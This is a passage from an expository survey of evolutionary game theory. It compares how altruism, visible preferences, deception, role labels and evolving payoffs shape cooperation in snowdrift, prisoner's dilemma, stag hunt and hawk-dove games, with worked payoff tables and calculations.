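| Payoff to | Partner is a defector | Partner is a conditional cooperator | Partner is a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
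| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cooperator | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

No type can dominate the population permanently. In a population of conditional cooperators, an unconditional cooperator does better than the rest, because conditional cooperators sometimes defect on each other but never on an unconditional cooperator. As unconditional cooperators take over, defectors can earn 5 points each time they meet one, and so multiply. Once defectors have replaced most of the cooperators, conditional cooperators return, since they lose nothing to defectors and earn more when they meet each other.

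Salahshour and Couzin explain the last step by saying that conditional cooperators cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. This accounts for their advantage over unconditional cooperators, who get 0 from a defector, but not over defectors, who earn more from cooperators than conditional cooperators do. Conditional cooperators gain on defectors only when they meet other conditional cooperators. With the payoffs above and the simulations' reproduction rule, they must slightly outnumber unconditional cooperators to do better than defectors.

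In the well-mixed run at R = 4.1, the average weight rises from 0 and cooperation reaches a high level, but both keep fluctuating as the three types replace each other. Players with high weights cooperate more and receive more cooperation, while those with low weights mostly meet defection. On a lattice, the cycles are weaker and defectors are rarer, though overall cooperation is only slightly higher. As R rises further, defectors gain less from exploiting cooperators, so unconditional cooperators become more common and the average weight increases. In the snowdrift game, a higher R reduced altruism.

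Salahshour and Couzin call this mechanism "rational reciprocity". A player that cares more about its partner changes the partner's best choice. This works between types but has the opposite effect among conditional cooperators who randomize. In a coordination game, unlike in snowdrift, the partner of a player with a higher weight must cooperate less to keep that player indifferent. At R = 4.1, conditional cooperators cooperate 75% of the time with a partner whose weight is 0.185 and 25% of the time with one whose weight is 0.195.

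If two conditional cooperators instead choose mutual cooperation, the equilibrium they both prefer, each earns 4.1 and unconditional cooperators lose their advantage. Unconditional cooperators can then replace conditional cooperators only through mutation and chance. Mutation pushes strongly in that direction, because eight out of ten new weights are above 0.2. In a population of the two cooperative types, defectors can spread once conditional cooperators fall below about 42%, again under the simulations' reproduction rule. Cycles could therefore continue, but their first step would be slower and less regular. Salahshour and Couzin report similar results in this game whichever equilibrium players select.

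In the prisoner's dilemma, fixed cooperators and defectors on a lattice sustain cooperation if reproduction rises exponentially with payoff, but not if it is proportional to payoff. Players with evolving weights cooperate under both rules, provided R is above 4.

That proviso matters because cooperation fails over three quarters of the range of R that Salahshour and Couzin examine, including R = 3, the value in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated game. Their results support the claim that cooperation can evolve in a prisoner's dilemma when a player gives up less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, that is, when T − R is less than P − S. This is more limited than their statement that evolving preferences can lead to "robust and universal cooperation across all classes of two-strategy games".

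### The stag hunt

For the stag hunt, Salahshour and Couzin fix R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and vary T from 1 to 5. At T = 2, δC is −0.5, so every player answers cooperation with cooperation. δD is 0.5, so players with higher weights always cooperate, while those with lower weights, including selfish players, answer defection with defection and are therefore conditional cooperators.

In the stag hunt simulations, two selfish players play the mixed equilibrium, in which each cooperates half the time, although they could both hunt the stag and earn 3 each. All four outcomes are equally likely, so the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.5. An unconditional cooperator earns 3 with every partner, because its partners can see that it will cooperate and have no reason to hunt hare.

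| Payoff to | Partner is selfish | Partner is an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 |

As long as selfish players sometimes meet each other, unconditional cooperators have the advantage and take over. The population then earns 3 on average, and weights can drift anywhere above 0.5 without changing anyone's behavior. A cooperator here gives its partner no reason to defect, unlike in the snowdrift game.

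Altruism brings this benefit only when it is strong. In a selfish population at T = 2, a mutant with a weight of 0.25 is still a conditional cooperator, and its partners cooperate with it only 25% of the time. It earns 1 on average, less than the 1.5 that everyone else earns. Altruism can still evolve in the main simulations because half of all mutants get a weight above 0.5 in a single step. In a very large population whose weights could change only in tiny steps, selection would keep them at 0. Salahshour and Couzin report that their results hold when they introduce mutations in other ways, so altruism still evolved in the variants they tried.

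The advantage of altruism also depends on how badly selfish players coordinate. If they always settled on mutual defection, they would earn 1, and altruists would gain even more by comparison. Selection would not favour altruism if selfish players always settled on mutual cooperation, because they would then earn 3. It is odd for them to settle on the mixed equilibrium, since it is unstable in a stag hunt.

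When T passes 3, defecting on a cooperator has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. δC is now positive, so players with the lowest weights defect unconditionally. At T = 3.5, players with weights below 0.14 are unconditional defectors, those between 0.14 and 0.29 are conditional cooperators, and those above 0.29 are unconditional cooperators. The three types coexist, as they do in the other prisoner's dilemma, where R is above 4. At T = 4, the thresholds cross, conditional cooperators disappear and cooperators decline. Defectors dominate at higher values of T.

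### The three classes side by side

The next table sets these results beside those from the snowdrift game, which depended on whether conditional defectors randomize or take one role each.

| Game | Possible types | Evolved outcome | Typical pair | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift, players randomize | Conditional defectors, cooperators | Weights gather at δC | Both cooperate | 2 at R = 2, 4 at R = 4 |
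| Snowdrift, players share a coin | Conditional defectors, cooperators | Conditional defectors | One cooperates, one defects | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, R = 3 | Defectors, conditional defectors, cooperators | Defectors | Both defect | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, R = 4.1 | Defectors, conditional cooperators, cooperators | Cycles among all three | Usually both cooperate, with bursts of defection | Fluctuates between 1 and 4.1 |
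| Stag hunt, T = 2 | Conditional cooperators, cooperators | Unconditional cooperators | Both cooperate | 3 |

Stable heterogeneous pairs appear only in the snowdrift game. The table also shows that evolution does not always lead players to perceive a coordination game. Conditional cooperators perceive one, but in the stag hunt they lose out to players whose best reply is always to cooperate, so evolution removes the coordination problem that players initially face.

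Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, compare the same three classes but let a different trait, sensitivity, evolve. Players meet repeatedly, and occasionally one compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned. A sensitive player nearly always switches if the other action is better, while an insensitive one switches more erratically. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more, so sensitivity keeps rising. In some stag hunts, the population splits into groups with different sensitivities.

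Players in the snowdrift game can earn more by behaving somewhat erratically. In an example with T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.1 and P = 0, two players with a sensitivity of 2 end up with one cooperating and the other defecting in 63% of rounds, and two with a sensitivity of 16 do so in 91%. But when one of each meet, the less sensitive player earns more. As the cooperator, it would lose only 0.1 by defecting, so it defects 45% of the times it reconsiders. Its more sensitive partner then tends to cooperate to escape mutual defection, which completes a swap of roles. The reverse swap is rarer because the less sensitive player would lose 0.5 by switching from defection to cooperation. Couto and colleagues find that sensitivity in this game stops rising at a finite level. The less sensitive player in their model gets the better role without caring about its partner or seeing the partner's preferences.

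### Responding to particular opponents

The altruism model fails in most prisoner's dilemmas because its players always choose a best reply. Players can do better if they instead inherit or develop different habits towards different partners. In Morozov and Feigel's *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an individual's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent. This requires the individual to recognize opponents consistently over repeated encounters. For example, it might cooperate with members of its own group and a second group but defect against members of a third.

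Morozov explains the payoffs in Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). Two cooperators get 10 each, two defectors get 0, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 20 and the cooperator loses 10. In the standard version, each individual cooperates with the same probability against every opponent, and average payoffs fall to 0 within about 500 generations. When the probability can depend on the opponent, cooperation often evolves.

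AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press release on the study, reports thousands of simulations in which populations repeatedly became highly cooperative. It also describes two populations followed for 2,000 generations. One remained contested for a while, then switched to nearly complete cooperation and stayed there despite new selfish mutants, while the other collapsed into defection. Rutgers University's *A Rutgers-led study offers a hopeful twist* reports that the researchers also tested the idea with neural networks that played repeated games.

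These payoffs fall on the border between the two regimes of the altruism model, because R equals T + S − P. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 10 whatever the partner does, so δC and δD are both one third and neither conditional type can exist. Defectors would beat cooperators, as they do below R = 4. The cooperation that Morozov and Feigel find must therefore come from something other than best replies in a single meeting.

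The payoffs suggest that a group's survival depends on how its members respond to types they have not met before. Members who cooperate with each other earn 10 per meeting. A newcomer gets at most 0 from members who defect on it, so it cannot easily invade, but it can earn 20 by defecting on members who cooperate with it.

Morozov's account in Nautilus fits this reasoning. A type that many others cooperate with multiplies quickly, but once it dominates, its members mostly meet each other. If they don't cooperate among themselves, the population collapses. Even if they do, a mutant eventually outcompetes them, and a chaotic transition follows until another group takes over. The resilience described in the press release is therefore better understood as long periods of stability than as strict evolutionary stability.

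Partner recognition leads both partners to cooperate here, and in pairs where one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator is exploited. Such a pair earns 10 points in total, half of what two cooperators earn, and the exploited partner would do better to defect. Conditional defection has no role unless the payoffs change.

### When the payoffs evolve

Payoffs can change because they depend on bodies and abilities that evolve. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (2024), Király, Varga and colleagues let fighting ability evolve alongside behaviour. In their model, this ability affects the chance of winning a fight and the cost of losing one. Evolution can also move a population from one class of game to another. In *The evolution of payoff matrices* (2011), Erol Akçay and Joan Roughgarden showed that mutants who give their partners incentives to cooperate can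 invade a population playing the prisoner's dilemma, and that the resulting game resembles hawk-dove.

*Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) traces a longer path with a simple model of predators that hunt in pairs. Each predator either stalks the herd or openly chases it. Chasing is riskier but makes the partner's hunt more likely to succeed, so it counts as cooperation. If both stalk, each has a 10% chance of a kill. If only one chases, it has a 20% chance and the stalker has a 42.5% chance. If both chase, each has a 40% chance.

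A predator of size m can kill prey of mass m³ but can eat only m. Stalking reduces its payoff by 0.1m, and chasing reduces it by 0.2m. Above size 1, a successful hunter leaves meat that an unsuccessful partner can eat. Behaviour adapts quickly to the current payoffs, while size evolves slowly. The payoffs at three sizes show how the game changes.

| Size | T (stalk beside a chaser) | R (both chase) | P (both stalk) | S (chase beside a stalker) | Game |
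|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.18 | Hawk-dove |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.51 | No conflict |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes hawk-dove at size m = 1, when S overtakes P. If a predator's partner stalks, chasing instead of stalking raises the predator's chance of a kill by ten percentage points. Up to size 1, this adds 0.1m³ to the benefit and 0.1m to the cost, so the predator gains nothing overall by chasing. Beyond size 1, chasing gives the higher payoff, and the partner's leftovers add to the benefit. Predators above a size of about 0.58 evolve to become larger, which takes a population that starts in the prisoner's dilemma through hawk-dove and beyond it. Smaller predators evolve to become even smaller, and Király and colleagues suggest that this could represent extinction or a move to other food.

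Conditional defectors would have an advantage during the middle stretch. At size 1.2, predators in the stable mixture chase 61% of the time and earn 0.29 on average. A single predator that could see what its partner was about to do, and did the opposite, would earn 0.35. Király and colleagues don't include such a predator, but their payoffs imply that it would lose this advantage if the population kept growing.

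At a size of about 1.41, one kill feeds both predators and everyone chases. Stalking and chasing then have the same payoff beside a chaser. Chasing is still an ESS because it has a higher payoff than stalking beside a rare stalker. But the tie depends on the numbers chosen, because the extra cost of chasing, 0.1m, exactly cancels the extra food it brings. If chasing cost slightly more, T would stay above R however large the predators became, and the game would never move beyond hawk-dove. Király and colleagues present the example as an arbitrary illustration and note that large predators in their model don't always reach a game in which everyone chases.

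## When any visible preference can evolve

The altruism model describes each player by a single number, the weight the player puts on the partner's payoff. But players could also enjoy punishing defectors or simply like to cooperate. The indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992, can include all such preferences, while objective payoffs still determine which ones spread. What evolves depends on which preferences can compete and whether partners can see them.

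### Why inefficient play is open to invasion

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) lets players have any preferences over the outcomes of a game. A snowdrift player may assign any utilities to the four outcomes, so altruism weights from 0 to 1 cover only a small part of the possibilities. Each player sees the partner's preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about them. If p is 1, every pair plays a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the two players' own preferences.

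An outcome is stable in this model if everyone earns the same objective payoff and no new type, entering in small numbers, can earn more than the residents. The game between a resident and an entrant may have several equilibria, and the residents must do at least as well as the entrant in all of them. Residents keep playing the same way against each other after the new type enters.

A population of selfish snowdrift players at R = 2 fails this test. They cooperate 25% of the time and earn 1.25. Suppose a few entrants arrive who are indifferent between all outcomes, so any behaviour is a best reply for them. In one possible equilibrium, they cooperate 25% of the time with residents, who then have no reason to change, and 75% of the time with each other. Entrants earn 1.25 from residents and 2.25 from each other. If they make up 1% of the population, they average 1.26 and the residents 1.25,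 so the entrants spread.

Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, compare this argument to the "secret handshake" that Arthur Robson described in 1990, which lets mutants recognize each other without residents noticing. Here the residents do see that the mutants are different, but they behave as before because they care only about outcomes, and meeting a mutant leads to the same outcome as before.

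Only efficient play is safe from such entrants. A strategy is efficient in this sense if two players who both use it each earn at least as much as they would if both used any other single strategy.

### Efficient play between identical players

Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, describes a restriction that is important in anti-coordination games. Players don't know whether they are the first or the second player, so two players of the same type must use the same strategy. They can randomize independently, but they cannot base their choices on the same coin flip or take turns.

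If both players cooperate with probability x, each earns

x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P.

In an anti-coordination game, this is highest at x = 1 if 2R is at least T + S. Otherwise it is highest at

x = (T + S − 2P) / (2(T + S − R − P)).

At R = 4, the efficient strategy is therefore to cooperate always, for a payoff of 4. At R = 2, it is to cooperate 75% of the time, for an average payoff of 2.25, well short of the heterogeneous pair's average of 3. Only 37.5% of meetings then have one cooperator and one defector, the same share as among selfish players, so the whole improvement over the selfish players' payoff of 1.25 comes from replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation.

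Dekel and colleagues' proof, which von Widekind adapts, shows that an efficient pure strategy is always stable in a two-action game. Mutual cooperation at R = 4 is therefore stable, even though a selfish player would rather defect on a cooperator. Conditional cooperators, which the altruism model excludes, protect it. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, construct residents of this kind, who are willing to cooperate with a partner certain to cooperate but strictly prefer to defect if there is any chance that the partner will defect. An entrant who defects even occasionally meets defection and earns at most 1. A selfish entrant earns at most 2.5, because in any equilibrium with a resident it cooperates while the resident defects at least half the time.

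The altruism model with a shared coin ended with conditional defectors earning 3 at R = 4. With a wider choice of visible preferences and no coin, a population can instead keep earning 4, and heterogeneous pairs disappear. By the same argument, mutual cooperation is stable in the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where the altruism model led to defection.

### No stable outcome at R = 2

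When the efficient strategy is mixed, Dekel and colleagues' model usually has no stable outcome. Von Widekind reports this as a general result for two-action games, and the running example shows why. A resident that cooperates 75% of the time must be indifferent between its two actions when its partner does the same. If the resident maximizes expected utility, this can happen in only three ways, and an entrant can exploit each of them.

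| Resident's best reply to a partner who cooperates more than 75% of the time | Best reply to one who cooperates less | Successful entrant | Entrant's payoff against residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either action | Either action | Always defects | Up to 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Always defects | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Cooperates 80% of the time | 2.6 |

Each payoff in the last column is higher than the 2.25 that residents earn from each other. The exception is a game where T equals S, because both roles in a heterogeneous pair have the same payoff and an entrant cannot gain by taking one role more often than the other.

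Von Widekind restores stability by dropping the requirement that preferences follow expected utility. The residents defect against everyone except a partner who cooperates exactly 75% of the time, and against that partner they are willing to cooperate with any probability up to 75%. An entrant who also cooperates exactly 75% of the time earns at most 2.25, while any other entrant meets a defector and earns at most 1. Von Widekind's case-by-case proof omits games where T > R ≥ S > P, which include the running example, but the residents it uses for the prisoner's dilemma also work for these games. With such preferences, every symmetric two-action game has a stable outcome.

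The repair is delicate because a resident must respond differently to 75% cooperation than to 74% or 76%. The repair also protects the population against only one new type at a time. Heller and Mohlin consider several new types that enter together, which can do something a single type cannot.

Suppose three visibly different types arrive in equal numbers, all indifferent between outcomes. They treat residents as residents treat each other. Among themselves, type 1 defects on type 2, type 2 defects on type 3, and type 3 defects on type 1, and the partner cooperates each time. Each type therefore gets 5 from the type it defects on and 1 from the type that defects on it. If it also earns 2.25 from its own kind, it averages 2.75 among the entrants, so the three types can invade even von Widekind's residents.

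The mixture of three types resists changes in their proportions, because every type does worse against itself than it does on average against the others. But new types can keep entering. When each of n types defects on half of the others, the average payoff is 3 − 0.75/n, which rises with n but never reaches 3. Heller and Mohlin prove that a game has no stable state in their model if players can reach the highest total payoff only by choosing different actions. This condition holds in the snowdrift game whenever T + S exceeds 2R.

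Their solution is to have chance assign visible roles before the game, so that everyone can share a rule such as "defect in the first role and cooperate in the second". At R = 2, this rule earns 3 on average, the highest average possible, and neither player gains by deviating, so it is stable. At R = 4, the rule still earns 3, but mutual cooperation would earn 4, so entrants that use a handshake to cooperate with each other can replace it.

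### Preferences about particular partners

The preferences discussed so far depend only on what the two players do. Herold and Kuzmics also let preferences depend on the partner's type, so a player may want to help one type and harm another even if both act identically.

Preferences about a partner's happiness can become circular. If a spiteful player is happy only when its partner is unhappy, and an altruistic partner is happy only when the spiteful player is happy, then the spiteful player is happy only when it is itself unhappy. Herold and Kuzmics avoid this by giving each type a label and letting preferences refer to labels instead of the partner's happiness.

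A type can behave in some fixed way towards its own kind and try to minimize the payoff of everyone else. Residents of this type recognize entrants and change their behaviour, so the secret handshake fails. Herold and Kuzmics prove that such a type can stabilize any symmetric outcome whose payoff exceeds the minmax payoff, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. The type remains stable even when every other conceivable preference can enter, and when recognition is slightly unreliable.

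In the running example, a player can guarantee itself 1 by cooperating. The discriminating residents hold entrants to at most 1 by defecting on them. A committed defector, who could collect 5 from every conditional defector, now gets 0. In the snowdrift game, residents profit from this punishment when the entrant gives in and cooperates, because they then get 5. They lose only when the entrant also defects, and such entrants are rare at first.

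At R = 2, a population could settle on any rate of cooperation above about 19%, and at R = 4, on any rate above about 18%. Both ranges include the selfish mixed equilibrium and full cooperation. Herold and Kuzmics conclude that visible preferences allow separate societies to play the same game in very different ways. In hawk-dove, an observer who knew the payoffs and knew that preferences were visible could not predict how often fights would occur.

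The list still has no cooperate-defect pairs among residents, because residents of a single type must play the same strategy against each other. Herold and Kuzmics note that their result extends to asymmetric outcomes if players can condition on their position. Discrimination can keep committed defectors out, but it doesn't determine which of two residents should cooperate.

Herold and Kuzmics argue that in most games, drift would eventually destabilize a population of players who don't discriminate, even if they play efficiently. Suppose R = 4 and everyone cooperates, earning 4. A new type appears that acts like the residents but would do anything to help one particular type that doesn't yet exist. It also earns 4, so it can replace the residents by chance. If the favoured type then arrives, it can defect on everyone and earn 5.

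### Complements and substitutes

In many games, players choose from a range of actions instead of two, such as how much effort to put into a shared task. Whether altruism evolves in these games depends on how partners respond to each other. Actions are strategic complements if more effort by one player makes more effort worthwhile for the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes less effort worthwhile.

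A short calculation shows why this matters. Let a player count each point of its partner's payoff as a points of its own, and let an extra unit of its effort lead the partner to change its effort by r units. The player chooses its effort so that

(effect of own effort on own payoff) + a × (effect of own effort on partner's payoff) = 0.

The effort that would bring it the highest objective payoff satisfies

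(effect of own effort on own payoff) + r × (effect of partner's effort on own payoff) = 0.

In a symmetric equilibrium, each player's effort affects the other's payoff equally, so the two conditions agree when a equals r. If the partner responds to an extra unit of effort with half a unit more, selection favours valuing the partner's payoff half as much as one's own, and if the partner responds with half a unit less, it favours an equal degree of spite. This holds whether effort helps or harms the partner, as long as the game has one equilibrium and players respond smoothly.

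Bester and Güth's 1998 result on stable altruism fits the first case, since in the interaction they study, each player's effort encourages the other's. The spiteful preferences that Bolle and Possajennikov found in 2000 fit the second. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) looked for general conditions instead of using one payoff formula, and tracked how the whole distribution of preferences changes over time. Heller and Mohlin credit them with showing that non-selfish preferences normally give an advantage when partners can see them. A visible preference works as a commitment, and in almost any game some commitment changes the partner's behaviour for the better.

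In a two-action game, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is (S − P) − (T + S − R − P)y if the partner cooperates with probability y. This advantage rises with y in a coordination game, making cooperation a complement, and falls with y in an anti-coordination game, making cooperation a substitute. A prisoner's dilemma can be of either kind. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the boundary is R = 4, the same value at which conditional cooperators replaced conditional defectors in the altruism model.

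The calculation predicts that altruism does badly in the snowdrift game, because a partner will defect if it sees that a player is sure to cooperate, and cooperate if it sees that the player is sure to defect. In the altruism model, however, selection favored altruism when players randomized, because the mixed equilibrium required partners to cooperate more with a more altruistic player.

### When partners cannot see preferences

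All these results depend on partners seeing each other's preferences, at least much of the time. If preferences are invisible, an unusual preference changes only its owner's behaviour and can only reduce the owner's number of offspring. Dekel and colleagues find that in this case every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the objective game, and that all strict equilibria, in which each player would do worse by deviating, are stable.

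For players without roles, this brings back the selfish mixture and its clashes. *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) describes a 2001 model by William Sandholm with a similar result. Sandholm's players know only how the population behaves as a whole, and in hawk-dove the population adjusts smoothly to the equivalent of the mixed equilibrium. In coordination games, behaviour can instead jump as preferences change.

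When players see their roles, heterogeneous pairs are strict equilibria, so they are stable at both values of R if preferences are hidden. At R = 4, however, even a little visibility can destabilize them. Suppose that entrants follow the roles as residents do, except that an entrant in the defector's role cooperates if it recognizes another entrant. Entrants earn the same as residents when they meet residents. If recognition succeeds with probability p, entrants average 3 + p with each other, compared with 3 for residents, so they can spread however small p is.

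This is an example of a result that Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, calls surprising. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict equilibrium may stop being stable even if players only rarely get a signal that fully reveals their partner's preferences. Pardo shows that every strict equilibrium remains stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. In the example, an entrant with a poor signal would often mistake a resident for another entrant and get 4 instead of 5. While entrants are rare, nearly all of an entrant's partners are residents, so the losses from these mistakes outweigh the gains.

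Mutual cooperation at R = 4 is fragile for a different reason. Heller and Mohlin find that an outcome in which everyone takes the same action can be stable under partial visibility only if it is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the snowdrift game is not a Nash equilibrium of the objective payoffs, so it becomes unstable as soon as p drops below 1. Heterogeneous pairs with visible roles at R = 2 meet both requirements and are stable at every value of p.

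Norman studies a different kind of imperfect visibility, in which each player always sees both players' biases but with a small error. The error leaves each pair with only one reasonable way to play. If the game has two strict equilibria under their biased payoffs, they play the risk-dominant one. In coordination games, selection then favours biases that support the better equilibrium. Cooperation can also survive in prisoner's dilemmas where a player gives up less payoff by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector.

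Norman describes hawk-dove as an "arms race" in biases. Risk dominance gives the better role to the player more strongly inclined to defect, just as it favoured the less altruistic partner in the altruism model. But Norman also allows biases so strong that a player defects whatever the other does. Two such players clash and get 0, while a milder player who gives way to one of them gets 1, so players can't all gain from stronger biases.

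### When players can fake their preferences

A visible preference for punishing defectors is valuable, so individuals would benefit from faking one. Heller and Mohlin quote Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson's warning: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences.

Each player in the model has preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two players of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best reply to that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both players have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

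Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each level above the lowest by its chance of deceiving a player at the lowest level. The smallest of these ratios is the effective cost of deception. In games where players can punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is no greater than this cost.

For mutual cooperation at R = 4, the gain from deviating is T − R = 1. If a player gives up 0.3 in payoff for a level of sophistication that deceives residents half the time, the effective cost is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the deceiver earns 4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 4.2, more than the residents' 4. If the same ability requires giving up 0.6, the effective cost is 1.2, the deceiver earns only 3.9, and cooperation holds. When the effective cost of deception is too low, no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and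 periods when several levels of sophistication coexist.

With roles at R = 2, by contrast, a player in a heterogeneous pair gains nothing by deviating, so deception that carries little fitness penalty doesn't threaten the pair.

Heller and Mohlin also combine deception with preferences about particular partners. In hawk-dove games, they find stable populations in which players with different levels of sophistication coexist. Players cooperate only with others at their own level. Those at higher levels exploit those at lower levels, but lose more fitness from being sophisticated.

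A simplified version at R = 2 shows how two levels of sophistication can earn equal payoffs. High-level players lose 2 points for their sophistication and always defect on low-level players, who cooperate. If each level makes up half the population, high-level players average 3.5 before the deduction and 1.5 after it, and low-level players also average 1.5. If high-level players become more common, they meet fewer low-level players to exploit and their advantage disappears. With equal shares, half of all meetings are between players of different levels, but the deduction removes most of the gain over the selfish average of 1.25. At R = 4, the same two types would not settle into a stable mixture, because each level does so well with its own kind that whichever is more common keeps growing.

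Heller and Mohlin suggest that one could also read the levels as social ranks. In this reading, the higher-ranking player sometimes dictates the lower-ranking player's choice, and keeping a high rank lowers fitness.

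## Labels that tell partners apart

A visible preference is informative because it limits what its owner will do, whereas a player with a label such as a coloured badge or an accent can still behave in any way. In *The evolution of taking roles* (2016), Herold and Kuzmics let labels evolve together with the way players respond to them. In a conflict game like the running example, having two labels makes no difference, but having three can reduce mutual defection by two thirds.

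Before each meeting in the model, a player adopts one of a fixed number of labels. Labels don't affect payoffs, and partners see each other's labels without error. A strategy consists of a label and an action to take against each label a partner might have. Players with different labels compete in the same population, unlike the buyers and sellers in the first section, who competed only within their own group, so players can switch to another label if those who have it earn more.

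Herold and Kuzmics write a, b, c and d for T, S, P and R. They use "anti-coordination game" only for specialization games, where S is greater than R.

### Same label, different label

All their results build on the lemma that, in any neutrally stable population, players with different labels take opposite actions when they meet, and players with the same label play the mixed equilibrium.

Two players with the same label are in the same position as players without labels, so only the mixed equilibrium is stable between them.

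Suppose that players with different labels, say red and blue, also randomize when they meet. At R = 2, everyone then earns an average of 1.25 from these meetings, whatever they do. Now suppose a few mutants appear, with the same proportions of red and blue as the residents. Red mutants defect against blue players, and blue mutants cooperate with red players. Mutants and residents both average 1.25 against residents of the other colour, but against mutants of the other colour, mutants average 3 and residents average 2.25. The mutants therefore spread, and once everyone follows their rule, nobody gains by breaking it. Reinhard Selten proved the corresponding result in 1980 for roles assigned from outside.

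Herold and Kuzmics suggest thinking of this as evolution at two speeds. For each pair of labels, players quickly settle who defects and who yields. Labels whose holders earn more under these conventions then slowly become more common.

### Two labels

With two labels, red and blue, players with one label have to yield to players with the other. Here, blue players cooperate with red players, who defect. The table compares the running example at R = 2 with a specialization game (T = 3, S = 2 and R = P = 0), in which partners must do different jobs to earn anything and one job is more pleasant.

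| Payoff to | Red partner, R = 2 | Blue partner, R = 2 | Red partner, specialization | Blue partner, specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.25 | 5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Blue | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.2 |

In the running example, red earns more than blue against either colour, so blue disappears. Once everyone is red, players can no longer use colour to tell each other apart, and they go back to randomizing and clashing. The same happens at R = 4 and in every other conflict game, because yielding in these games never earns more than the mixed equilibrium.

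An all-red population is only neutrally stable. At R = 2, blue entrants earn less than residents as long as reds defect on them more than 75% of the time. But while nobody wears blue, selection doesn't maintain reds' tendency to defect on blue. If reds drift towards cooperating with blue, a blue player who defects on them can earn up to 5, and blue takes over without reducing the population's clashes.

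In the specialization game, yielding to red pays 2, which is more than the 1.2 from randomizing, so blue does better than red when red is very common. If r is the share of reds, the two labels earn the same when

1.2r + 3(1 − r) = 2r + 1.2(1 − r).

This gives r = 9/13, or about 69%, and the mixture is an ESS. Everyone earns about 1.75, which is more than the 1.2 they would earn without labels but less than the average of 2.5 in a heterogeneous pair, because 57% of meetings are still between players of the same colour. Equal numbers of reds and blues would raise the average to 1.85, but reds would then earn 2.1 and blues 1.6, so players would switch to red.

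### Three labels in a circle

With three labels, no label has to rank highest or lowest. For example, red can defect on blue, blue on green, and green on red, with the partner cooperating each time. At R = 2, the payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to | Red partner | Blue partner | Green partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |

If the three colours are equally common, everyone earns 7.25/3, or about 2.42. Both players defect in about 19% of meetings, compared with 56% without labels.

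The colours return to equal shares after a disturbance. If red rises to 40% and the others fall to 30% each, green earns 2.68, red 2.30 and blue 2.28. Green therefore spreads at red's expense, and then blue, which defects on green, benefits. The shares circle around equality and gradually approach it, because a player earns 3 on average from the other two colours and only 1.25 from its own.

Committed defectors can't exploit this population. An entrant who wears red and defects on everyone clashes with green players, who expect reds to yield, and so averages 2.08, less than the residents' 2.42. Committed defectors did well against the conditional defectors of the first section because those partners could see that they would never yield, whereas partners here see only a colour.

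Players who treat their own colour differently are a greater threat. At R = 4, residents of the circle earn 2.83 from each other, and players of the same colour cooperate with each other half the time. Suppose an entrant wears red, always cooperates with other reds and otherwise follows the conventions. It also earns 2.83 from residents, but it earns 4 from its own kind while residents average 3.5 from it, so it spreads. At R = 2, the same entrant would earn only 2 from its own kind while residents would average 3.42 from it, so it would not spread.

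Herold and Kuzmics prove that the circle is an ESS if R is below (T + S)/2, which is 3 in the running example, and not even neutrally stable if R is above it. The textbook hawk-dove and snowdrift games lie on the boundary, because 2R equals T + S in both, so a small change in the payoff for mutual cooperation could make the circle an ESS or destabilize it. On the boundary itself, the circle is neutrally stable but not an ESS, because some mutants do exactly as well as the residents.

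At R = 4, only populations with a single label are neutrally stable. They earn 2.5, although heterogeneous pairs would average 3. When R is above about 4.33, randomizing already earns more than 3 on average, so labels would only lower the population's payoff.

Larger circles work too if the number of labels is odd, because each label can then defect on half of the others and yield to the rest. With n equally common labels, the average payoff is

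(mixed-equilibrium payoff)/n + (1 − 1/n)(T + S)/2.

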